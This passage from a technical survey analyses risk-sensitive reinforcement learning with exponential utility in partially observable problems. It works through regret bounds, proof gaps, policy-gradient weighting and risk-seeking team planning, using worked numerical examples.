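Here $L=\ln(MN|S||\Omega||A|/\delta)$, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The term $u$ accounts for uncertainty about transitions, and $v$ accounts for uncertainty about observations. Lee and colleagues use the same two kinds of bonus. They point out that an agent that knew the transitions would still have to visit each state to learn what observations it produces.

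**Going backward.** At the last step, the agent compares its actions after every history by computing

$$\sum_o\sum_{s'}\hat\sigma^{a,o}(s')\,\hat G^{o}_{t+1}(s')$$

and chooses the action with the smallest value. It then computes $\hat G_t(s)$ from the recursion with estimated probabilities, subtracts the bonus $\eta_t(s,a)$ for the chosen action, and moves any result outside the possible range from 1 to $e^{\gamma(N-t)}$ to the nearest end of that range. It repeats this for each earlier step.

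**Acting and counting.** The agent plays one episode with the resulting policy, receives the hidden states, updates its counts, and starts again.

The bonus falls slowly. For example, in a problem with two states, two actions, two observations and ten steps, with $M=10^6$ and $\delta=0.01$, $u_t(s,a)$ stays at its maximum of 1 until the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ about 4,100 times. Until then, the algorithm sets $\hat G_t(s)$ to 1, as if every cost after that action were zero.

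### The regret bound

Zhang and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-4\delta$, the regret after $M$ episodes is at most

$$48\,\frac{e^{\gamma N}-1}{\gamma}\,\sqrt{NL}\,\sqrt M\,\Big(\sqrt{|S|}+N\sqrt{|S|^2|A|}+N\sqrt{|S||\Omega|}+N\Big).$$

Their headline version is simpler but looser, because it multiplies terms that the detailed version adds:

$$O\Big(\frac{e^{\gamma N}-1}{\gamma N}\;N^2\sqrt{M\,|S|^2|A||\Omega|}\;\sqrt{NL}\Big).$$

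For example, with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 observations, the two main terms in the bracket add up to $34N$, while the headline version has $89N$ instead.

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt M$ | An estimate's error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits |
| $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}$ for transitions, $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert}$ for observations | The agent divides its visits among this many cases |
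| A further $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert}$ or $\sqrt{\lvert\Omega\rvert}$ | Each unknown distribution has this many entries |
| $N^2$ | Errors occur at $N$ steps, and each can affect up to $N$ units of later cost |
| $\sqrt{NL}$ | The error bounds have to hold for all histories and episodes at once |
| $(e^{\gamma N}-1)/(\gamma N)$ | Exponential utility magnifies errors in the probabilities of costly outcomes |

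The $\sqrt N$ in the fifth row seems avoidable. It arises because Zhang and colleagues apply an error bound to each of the exponentially many histories. Their appendix also contains a bound on the error of an estimated distribution as a whole. That bound covers every function of the next state, so it holds for all histories at once.

As $\gamma$ tends to 0, the bound becomes one for expected cost and can be compared with that of Lee and colleagues. The observation term is of the same order in both, but the transition term is larger in BVVI by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|N}$, which is 10 for a problem with ten states and ten steps. Part of this factor may come from allowing the probabilities to change from step to step. The improvement that Zhang and colleagues claim over the earlier result is only in terms that hardly grow with the number of episodes.

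The explicit constants show how weak the guarantee is in practice. In the ten-step problem with two states, two actions and two observations, no policy can fall short of the optimum by more than 10 per episode. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on average regret falls below 10 only after nearly 8 billion episodes. With $\gamma=1$, it takes about $2\times10^{16}$ episodes. BVVI may learn much faster, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

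### Exponential growth in risk aversion

Zhang and colleagues describe their regret as polynomial, which holds for the number of states, actions, observations and episodes but not for $\gamma N$, the risk parameter times the largest possible total cost. The risk factor $(e^{\gamma N}-1)/(\gamma N)$ is about 1.7 when $\gamma N=1$ and about 2,200 when $\gamma N=10$. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor, which is about 3 when $\gamma N=1$ and 4.9 million when $\gamma N=10$.

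In the earlier lottery over a loss of 1000, the two values of $\gamma N$ correspond to agents that would pay up to 82 and 700, respectively, for full insurance, so neither value is extreme.

No algorithm can avoid exponential growth altogether. Suppose that $\gamma=1$ and that a trap costs 1 at each of ten steps. A 1-in-22,000 chance of falling into the trap adds only 0.0005 to the expected cost, but it adds 0.69 to the entropic risk. If one action carries this chance and another carries twice the chance, their entropic risks are 0.69 and 1.10. The agent cannot tell which action is worse until it has fallen into the trap several times, which takes tens of thousands of episodes. Until then, it will choose the worse action about half the time.

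The same argument works for other values. The agent needs about $e^{\gamma N}$ episodes to tell the actions apart, and each wrong choice adds a fixed multiple of $1/\gamma$ to its regret. When $M$ is about $e^{\gamma N}$, the regret is therefore of order $M/\gamma$, or $e^{\gamma N/2}\sqrt M/\gamma$.

Fei and co-authors proved a lower bound of this kind in 2020 for problems with visible states. It also applies to POMDPs, since a problem with visible states is a POMDP in which the observation identifies the state. Liang and Luo (2022) repair the proof in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*. They also prove a bound that grows with the numbers of states and actions, but only for risk-seeking agents. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) gives such a bound for risk-averse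 agents, with $\gamma N/3$ in the exponent.

The next table compares the risk factors in these bounds. Each bound also contains other factors, so the growth down a column matters more than the individual numbers.

| γN | BVVI, upper bound | Fei and co-authors (2020), lower bound | Risk-averse lower bound (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 29 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 15 | 2.7 |
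| 20 | 24 million | 1,100 | 39 |

All three columns eventually grow exponentially, and so does the gap between the upper and lower bounds. It is not known how much of the growth in the BVVI bound is inherent to the problem and how much comes from the algorithm or its analysis.

The gap used to be far larger because the upper bound in the 2020 paper contained an additional factor of $e^{\gamma N^2}$. For ten steps, this factor is about 22,000 when $\gamma N=1$ and about $10^{43}$ when $\gamma N=10$. Fei and colleagues removed it in their 2021 paper by changing how they track errors. The earlier proof converted exponentials back to units of cost at every step, and each conversion could multiply the error by $e^{\gamma N}$. The later proof converts only once, at the end, so each step before that multiplies the error by at most $e^{\gamma}$.

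They also made the exploration bonus shrink towards the end of the episode, in proportion to $e^{\gamma(N-t)}-1$, because there is less remaining cost for the agent to misestimate. BVVI scales its bonus by the same factor.

The growth also occurs in problems without a fixed number of steps. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* covers discounted problems with visible states, where the learner can sample any state and action at will and uses a nested entropic risk like Porteus's. The number of samples needed grows exponentially, and the exponent is the risk parameter divided by one minus the discount factor. With a risk parameter of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the exponent is 10.

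### The proof and its gaps

The proof uses optimism, a common approach in reinforcement learning. The bonuses should make the estimated risk of the chosen policy no higher than the true risk of the optimal one. The regret in an episode is then at most the difference between the chosen policy's true and estimated risks, which shrinks as the agent collects data.

With high probability, the estimation errors at every step are smaller than the bonuses. By backward induction, $\hat G_t(s)$ is then at most $G_t(s)$ for any fixed policy and every hidden state. All entries are at least 1, where the logarithm has a slope of at most 1, so the error in entropic risk is at most $1/\gamma$ times the error in the expected exponential. (A small extra term accounts for the unknown initial distribution.)

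Let $\Delta_t$ be the average error in the beta vector at step $t$ when the agent follows its policy in the true environment. Comparing the two recursions gives

$$\Delta_t\le e^{\gamma}\Delta_{t+1}+4\,\mathbb E[\eta_t].$$

An error at step $t$ therefore grows by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma t}$ as it propagates back to the start. The bonus at that step is at most $e^{\gamma(N-t)}-1$, so the product of the growth factor and the bonus is at most $e^{\gamma N}-1$, which produces the exponential factor in the regret bound.

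We now add up the bonuses over all episodes. Each bonus is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_t(s,a)}$, where $n_t(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair $(s,a)$ at step $t$. For a given step, the sum of these terms over the visited pairs is at most $2\sqrt{M|S||A|}$, because every visit to a pair increases its count. If the sum were over histories instead, the bound would have the number of histories, which is exponentially large, under the square root.

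The argument has a gap at the optimism step, which requires the chosen policy to have the lowest estimated risk after the algorithm has subtracted all the bonuses. The printed algorithm compares the actions at each step before it subtracts that step's bonus, so an action's bonus can influence earlier decisions but not the decision whether to take that action.

This can stop the agent from correcting a mistake. Suppose it tries a good action once and, by bad luck, ends up in a costly state that it already knows well from other episodes. In its estimated model, the action always leads to that state. The agent gets no bonus in that state to offset the bad estimate, so it may never try the action again.

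Fei and colleagues avoid this in their algorithm for visible states by including the bonus before they compare actions. With hidden states, the same change would not quite be enough, because BVVI also clips each entry of the beta vector to its possible range. Suppose two hidden states have equal weight, and the agent can choose between continuations with beta vectors $(1,\,5)$ and $(2.5,\,3)$. The agent chooses the second because its sum is lower. At the step before, the algorithm subtracts a bonus of 4 in the second state and raises any result below 1 to 1. The vectors become $(1,\,1)$ and $(2.5,\,1)$, so the first would have been the better choice.

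An agent could restore optimism by comparing complete plans at the start of each episode, with every bonus and adjustment included. The regret bound might then hold with minor changes, but the algorithm would be unusable because even the small ten-step problem has about $10^{308}$ such plans.

A smaller error concerns policies that choose at random. The printed Bellman equation gives such a policy the plain average of its action values. If two equally likely actions have entropic risks of 0 and 2 and $\gamma=1$, this gives 1, but the correct value is

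$$\ln\frac{e^0+e^2}{2}\approx1.43.$$

The error does not affect the algorithm, because the derivation in the appendix has the correct form and BVVI always selects a single action. But the distinction matters for the paper's sample complexity result, which concerns the average performance of all the policies from training. An agent that picks one of these policies at random for each new episode has a higher entropic risk than the average of the policies' risks, unless those risks are all equal.

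### Few episodes, many calculations

"Provably efficient" in the paper's title refers only to the number of episodes. BVVI pools its data by hidden state but still plans by history, storing a risk belief and a beta vector for every possible history and recomputing them all before each episode. With two actions and two observations, there are about 1.4 million histories of up to ten steps and 1.5 trillion of up to twenty.

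Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BVVI is computationally inefficient, like other exact methods for POMDPs, and suggest approximating it with point-based planning. Lee and colleagues separate learning from planning more clearly. Their algorithm estimates a model and passes it to a planner that they assume is exact. An approximate planner would weaken the guarantee by the size of its error.

The paper on BVVI contains no experiments, even on a problem small enough for exact planning. It is therefore unknown how far actual regret lies below the bound, or whether the misplaced bonus causes trouble in practice. The machine-replacement problem has only two states, two actions and two signals, so a simulation of it could test both.

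No later paper seems to have corrected or improved the algorithm. An obvious extension would be to problems with too many states to count. For expected reward, Lee and colleagues give a second algorithm that chooses among candidate models by how well they fit the revealed states. The number of episodes it needs depends on the complexity of these models, not on the number of states or observations. Zhang and colleagues leave the corresponding result for exponential utility to future work.

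## Learning from observations alone

Beta Vector Value Iteration can count transitions because it receives the hidden states after every episode. A learner that never receives the hidden states needs a substitute for the exact risk belief. It can estimate a model from its observations, use a prior distribution over possible models, or train a memory directly.

All three approaches still need some information about costs. In the two-history example, the good and bad states produce the same observations, so the learner could never tell from observations alone that the gamble is dangerous. It must either know the cost of each hidden state or find out the total cost after each training episode.

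### Estimating the model while controlling it

In *Estimation of Hidden Markov Models for Partially Observed Risk Sensitive Control Problems*, Frankpitt and Baras consider a finite system with a known cost function but unknown transition and observation probabilities. An estimator and a risk-sensitive controller run at the same time, and both use a buffer of the latest actions and observations.

The estimator cannot count hidden events directly, so it uses expected counts. In one version of the machine-replacement problem, the failure probability is 0.1 and the sensor is right 80% of the time. If the operator keeps a working machine and the signal is "failed", the probability under the current model that the machine failed in that step is $0.08/0.26\approx0.31$, so the estimator counts 0.31 of a failure. If the operator keeps the machine again and the next signal is also "failed", the expected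 count for the first step rises to 0.58. The estimator averages these counts over time and uses them to move the model a small step towards higher likelihood. The step size shrinks like $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of steps so far. This is an online version of the Baum–Welch algorithm, the standard way to fit a hidden Markov model to recorded data.

The controller uses the estimated model to solve the Bellman equation for the risk belief over the next $K$ steps. It computes its current risk belief by starting from a fixed vector at the beginning of the buffer and applying the usual update for each buffered action and observation, so costs from before the buffer have no effect. The agent needs two filters, one to compute the ordinary probabilities used for the expected counts and another to compute the risk belief used to choose actions.

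The controller also randomizes its choices, giving every action at least a small probability $\delta$, so that the estimator keeps receiving data about all of them. In the two-history example with $\gamma=1$, gambling 5% of the time after the costly first action would raise the entropic risk from 2.43 to 2.45. Frankpitt and Baras show that this loss vanishes as $\delta$ tends to 0.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the estimates converge to a neighbourhood of the true model. Starting with smaller steps improves the bound. The theorem requires every action to keep a positive probability and the transition and observation matrices to be primitive, meaning that some power of each matrix has only positive entries. Because the value function depends continuously on the model, the policy then approaches the best one in the randomised class. *Estimation of hidden Markov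 models for a partially observed risk sensitive control* (Frankpitt and Baras, 1998) summarises the same work.

If the condition on transition matrices applies to each action separately, the machine-replacement problem violates it, as it violates the mixing condition for average cost. Random replacements may be enough, because they allow the machine to reach either state from the other.

Observations identify a hidden Markov model only up to the names of its states. Swapping "working" and "failed" throughout the model leaves the probability of every observation sequence unchanged but attaches the cost of a failed machine to the working one, so a controller using the swapped model would be cautious about the wrong state. The estimator therefore needs a starting model close enough to the truth, or some known structure that determines which state is which.

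Frankpitt and Baras report no simulations and call their results preliminary. They warn that maximum likelihood performs poorly as the number of parameters grows, because the set of starting points that lead to the right model shrinks. To avoid this, they were considering learning the update of the risk belief directly, without a model.

### A prior over models

An agent with a prior $\xi(\mu)$ over possible models $\mu$ can treat the unknown model as a part of the hidden state that never changes. The objective becomes

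$$\sum_\mu\xi(\mu)\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[e^{\gamma C}\big],$$

and for small $\gamma$ the entropic risk is approximately

$$\mathbb E[C]+\frac\gamma2\Big(\mathbb E_\xi\big[\operatorname{Var}_\mu(C)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_\xi\big(\mathbb E_\mu[C]\big)\Big).$$

The first variance comes from chance within each model, and the second from not knowing which model is right. An agent with exponential utility is averse to both, so it needs no separate rule for model uncertainty. If it sees its state and its costs, the ordinary posterior over models is enough. If either is hidden, as in the house-selling example, it needs a risk belief over model-state pairs.

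Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, want an agent that is averse only to ignorance of the model, which they call epistemic risk. In terms of costs, their agent minimises

$$\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_\mu\xi(\mu)\,e^{\gamma\,\mathbb E_\mu[C]}.$$

The exponential now applies to the average cost under each model, so random variation around that average no longer affects the objective. The next table compares the two objectives for ten payments of plus or minus 1, with $\gamma=1$.

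| What the agent doesn't know | Entropic risk of the total | Epistemic objective |
|---|---|---|
| One sign, fixed for all ten payments | 9.31 | 9.31 |
| Ten flips of a coin known to be fair | 4.34 | 0 |
| Ten flips of a coin that gives +1 with probability 1/4 or 3/4 | 6.87 | 4.31 |

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe the first objective as sensitive only to chance within the models. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because the agent's only uncertainty there is about the model, and the entropic risk accounts for all of it.

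Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's objective suits someone who runs many copies of the same system. If a thousand cars share one control program, independent bad luck mostly averages out across them, but a mistake in the program's model affects them all. Their own argument is based on autonomous driving, where they see the environment as nearly deterministic and most uncertainty as lack of information.

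The first of two proposed algorithms works backwards through time, keeps a separate value for each model, and picks the action with the best average utility across models. It holds the belief over models fixed while it plans, so the plan doesn't account for what the agent will learn while acting. The second algorithm samples models from the posterior, simulates episodes in each, and updates a neural-network policy with gradient steps that give more weight to models with bad average outcomes.

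The experiments give limited support. On a grid with unknown dynamics, averaged over about 100 runs, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, and risk-seeking agents had higher regret. In an option-pricing task, the agent with the weakest risk aversion, 0.001, was overly cautious, while agents with parameters of 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral one. Stronger risk aversion should make an agent more cautious, so something other than the objective probably affected these results. Both tasks have visible states, so neither tests a risk belief.

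### A policy gradient that needs no belief

An agent can also adjust its policy by trial and error, without using a model. At step $t$, it computes its memory $m_t$ from its previous memory, its last action and the new observation. The memory could be the last three observations, a counter, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid m)$, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives the probability of each action $a$ when the memory is $m$.

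The probability of a complete episode $\tau$, including its hidden states, is

$$P_\theta(\tau)=b_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{N-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid m_t)\,T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,O(s_{t+1},a_t,o_{t+1}).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy terms depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla P_\theta=P_\theta\,\nabla\ln P_\theta$, the gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[e^{\gamma C}\big]=\mathbb E\Big[e^{\gamma C}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid m_t)\Big].$$

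Dividing by $\gamma\,\mathbb E[e^{\gamma C}]$ gives the gradient of the entropic risk. This formula contains no transition probabilities, observation probabilities, or belief. The agent runs episodes, records its memories and actions, and learns the total cost $C$ at the end of each one. It then makes actions from high-cost episodes less likely relative to those from low-cost ones. If the memory update has trainable parameters, the gradient also passes through $m_t$.

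The formula holds for any memory, but a poor memory limits how good the agent's policy can be. A recurrent network could in principle learn to compute the risk belief, but the formula does not guarantee that it will. Gradient steps may also end at a local optimum.

### Why the past must stay in the weight

For expected cost, the agent can reduce noise in the gradient estimate by weighting each action only by the costs that follow it, because past costs form a separate term that contributes zero to the gradient on average. Under exponential utility, past costs multiply the future-cost term instead of adding to it, since $e^{\gamma C}=e^{\gamma K_t}e^{\gamma F_t}$, where $K_t$ is the cost before time $t$ and $F_t$ is the cost from then on.

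Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, derive the exact gradient for visible states and then drop the factor that depends on past rewards. They argue that past rewards are independent of later choices, so the factor's average can be taken outside the expectation as a constant. This is a mistake because past and future rewards can both depend on the present state. If the state is visible and the policy has separate parameters for every state and step, the mistake only multiplies each part of the gradient by a positive number, but with hidden states it can reverse the gradient's direction.

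In the two-history example, let $p$ be the probability of gambling after the costly first action. The exact derivative of the expected exponential with respect to $p$ is $15.48-11.40=4.08$, so the agent should gamble less. Without the past factor, the derivative is $2.53-2.72=-0.19$, so the agent learns to gamble more, as it would if it acted on the ordinary belief.

The same problem affects actor-critic methods, in which a second network, the critic, predicts future costs so that the policy can learn from less noisy signals. Suppose we take such a method for visible states and replace the state with a recurrent memory. A critic that learns the average of $e^{\gamma F_t}$ for each memory and action will rank the actions wrongly whenever hidden past costs matter. One remedy is to weight each training sample by $e^{\gamma K_t}$ when fitting the critic. After the costly action in the example,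 the weighted critic's values are 3.69 for gambling and 2.72 for playing safe, which is the right order. If the agent sees its exact costs while acting, it can feed them into its memory instead, which makes the unweighted critic correct.

The past factor also limits which baselines work. A baseline is a quantity the learner subtracts from the weight to reduce noise. For the action at step $t$, the learner can subtract anything it could compute before choosing that action, including $e^{\gamma K_t}$ times a prediction of the future. Subtracting such a quantity leaves the average gradient unchanged, even when the state is hidden.

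### How the weights grow

The exact gradient is often too noisy to use because a few episodes with high cost $C$ dominate it. Let $w=e^{\gamma C}/\mathbb E[e^{\gamma C}]$ be the normalised weight of an episode. Its average is 1, and about $\mathbb E[w^2]$ sampled episodes carry as much information as one would if all weights were equal.

Suppose each of $N$ steps costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Then

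$$\mathbb E[w^2]=\left(\frac{2\,(1+e^{2\gamma})}{(1+e^{\gamma})^2}\right)^{N}=\big(1+\tanh^2(\gamma/2)\big)^N.$$

| γ | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 339 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 250 million |
| 2 | 97 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

For a Gaussian total cost, $\mathbb E[w^2]$ is exactly $e^{\gamma^2\operatorname{Var}(C)}$. Sampling therefore works while $\gamma$ times the standard deviation of the total cost is around 1 or less, but quickly becomes infeasible above that. With too few episodes, the problem may go unnoticed because the sample lacks the high-cost episodes that should dominate the gradient.

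Granados and Pacheco address a related numerical problem for visible states. Their critic learns the logarithm of the exponential value, and they normalise and clip its gradient. On CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, a critic that represents the exponential value directly led to an optimal policy at only one of four risk parameters between −1 and 1, while the stabilised critic did so at all four. CartPole has deterministic dynamics, so this tests numerical stability, not how well the method handles risk. The method prevents overflow, but it gives the agent no information about bad episodes it has never sampled.

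### Tests with neural networks

Noorani and colleagues test an actor-critic method and a policy-gradient method that drops the past factor. The critic uses the same kind of recursion as Porteus's criterion, which they note is exact for the exponential of the total only without discounting. They advise choosing the risk parameter closest to zero that still has an effect.

In one experiment, agents trained for 2,000 episodes to balance a pole of length 0.5 and were then tested on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, with ten independent runs. The risk-averse actor-critic performed best when the pole length changed. The risk-neutral version needed 5,000 training episodes to reach a similar level on the original pole. In a simulated lunar landing with wind, only the risk-averse agent learned a near-optimal policy.

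Risk aversion may not be the whole explanation. Risk-seeking agents also beat the risk-neutral one in several tests, which suggests that the exponential weights change not only the goal but also the speed or stability of learning. The convergence proof does not resolve this, because it assumes that the gradient always points towards the best parameters, which is generally false for neural networks because they can have several local optima.

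In all of these tests, the policies take the full current state as input and have no memory. Changing the pole's length adds an unknown constant, but the agent encounters it only after training and cannot adapt to it. The experiments therefore measure robustness to a changed environment and provide no evidence about learning a risk belief.

Research on memory in reinforcement learning could help fill this gap. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that deep reinforcement learning uses recurrent networks to approximate a sufficient statistic of the history. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses simpler memories. For a state that moves through a fixed cycle, it proves a bound on the probability that a memory keeping a fading sum of log-likelihoods ranks a wrong state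 first.

The risk belief has a similar form in such a system. If every state has exactly one predecessor under the action taken, the sum in the update has a single term, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\sigma'(s')=\ln\sigma(s)+\gamma\,c(s,a)+\ln O(s',a,o).$$

A linear memory could store the exact risk belief by adding $\gamma$ times the cost to each log-likelihood, provided old terms do not decay. When several states can lead to the same next state, the update adds exponentials before taking the logarithm, so a linear memory of log-weights is no longer exact.

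A direct test would be to train a recurrent agent on the total cost of each episode in a task with hidden running costs, then compare its choices after pairs of histories with the same ordinary belief but different risk beliefs.

### Risk-seeking search for teams

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, use risk-seeking exponential utility only to improve the search for a policy with high expected reward. The planner knows the model. The agents share a reward, but each sees only its own observations. Each agent has a small memory, often with two possible values, and chooses its action and next memory value based on its current memory and observation.

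A common search method improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, but it can get stuck. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. They earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing A with probability 0.9, the first agent expects 0.8 from A and −8.4 from B. It settles on A, the second agent does the same, and they never find the better outcome of both choosing B.

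A risk-seeking agent maximises $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda R}]$ with $\lambda>0$, which corresponds to $\gamma=-\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, A is worth about 6.7 to the first agent and B about 40, so it switches to B and the second agent follows. The first agent switches only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.55.

The full algorithm, risk-seeking conservative policy iteration (RS-CPI), starts with random policies and a positive $\lambda$. It works backwards from the last step, improving each agent's choices in turn, and mixes each new choice with the old policy so that no option is ruled out too early. It gradually lowers $\lambda$ to 0, then optimizes the ordinary expected reward until the policies stop improving. Its running time is polynomial in the sizes of the model and the memories. Finding an optimal team policy, however, is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in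 general.

Sinha and colleagues state that each update improves the risk-seeking objective at any fixed $\lambda$, so performance converges to a point where no agent can gain by changing its choice at a single step. The proof adds the risk of past rewards to the risk of future rewards, which is correct only when $\lambda=0$ or when past and future rewards are independent. The update uses ordinary probabilities for what an agent cannot see, so it does not account for rewards the team has already earned in each hidden state.

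An update can lower the expected exponential of total reward. In one example, two hidden states are equally likely, and the team has already earned 2 in the first state and 0 in the second. One action now pays 1 in the first state only, and another pays 1.5 in the second state only. At $\lambda=1$, the update chooses the second action because its expected exponential of future reward is higher, at 2.74 against 1.86. But when past reward is included, the second action gives only 5.94 against 10.54 for the first. At $\lambda=0$, the second action is better and the proof is valid, so the final stage keeps its guarantee of a local optimum for expected reward.

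The flaw would matter to anyone who wanted a risk-averse team. The fix is to weight each combination of hidden state and memories by its probability times the exponential of past reward, as the risk belief does. With everything else fixed, the full objective is linear in one agent's choice probabilities at one step, so the best choice under these weights never lowers the objective.

The next table shows the total expected reward for RS-CPI, run with two memory values per agent, and for two planners that use longer histories.

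| Problem and number of steps | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA* | RS-CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
| Dec-Tiger, 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
| Recycling robots, 100 | 308.78 | 308.79 | 308.79 |
| Box pushing, 50 | 1,134.70 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 |
| Mars rovers, 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 252.63 |

RS-CPI nearly matches or beats the other planners except on Dec-Tiger, where two agents must agree on which door to open after hearing unreliable signals of a tiger's position. The 100-step score on Dec-Tiger rises from −123 with one memory value to 120 with two and 152 with four, but extra memory makes little difference on Mars rovers.

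Risk-seeking contributes much of the performance on some problems. Without it, the score over 100 steps falls from 2,352 to 771 on box pushing and from 253 to 179 on Mars rovers. However, these tests used the settings that Sinha and colleagues had tuned for the full algorithm, which may exaggerate the difference. They also chose the initial $\lambda$ and the mixing rate separately for each problem and reported the best of five starting points.
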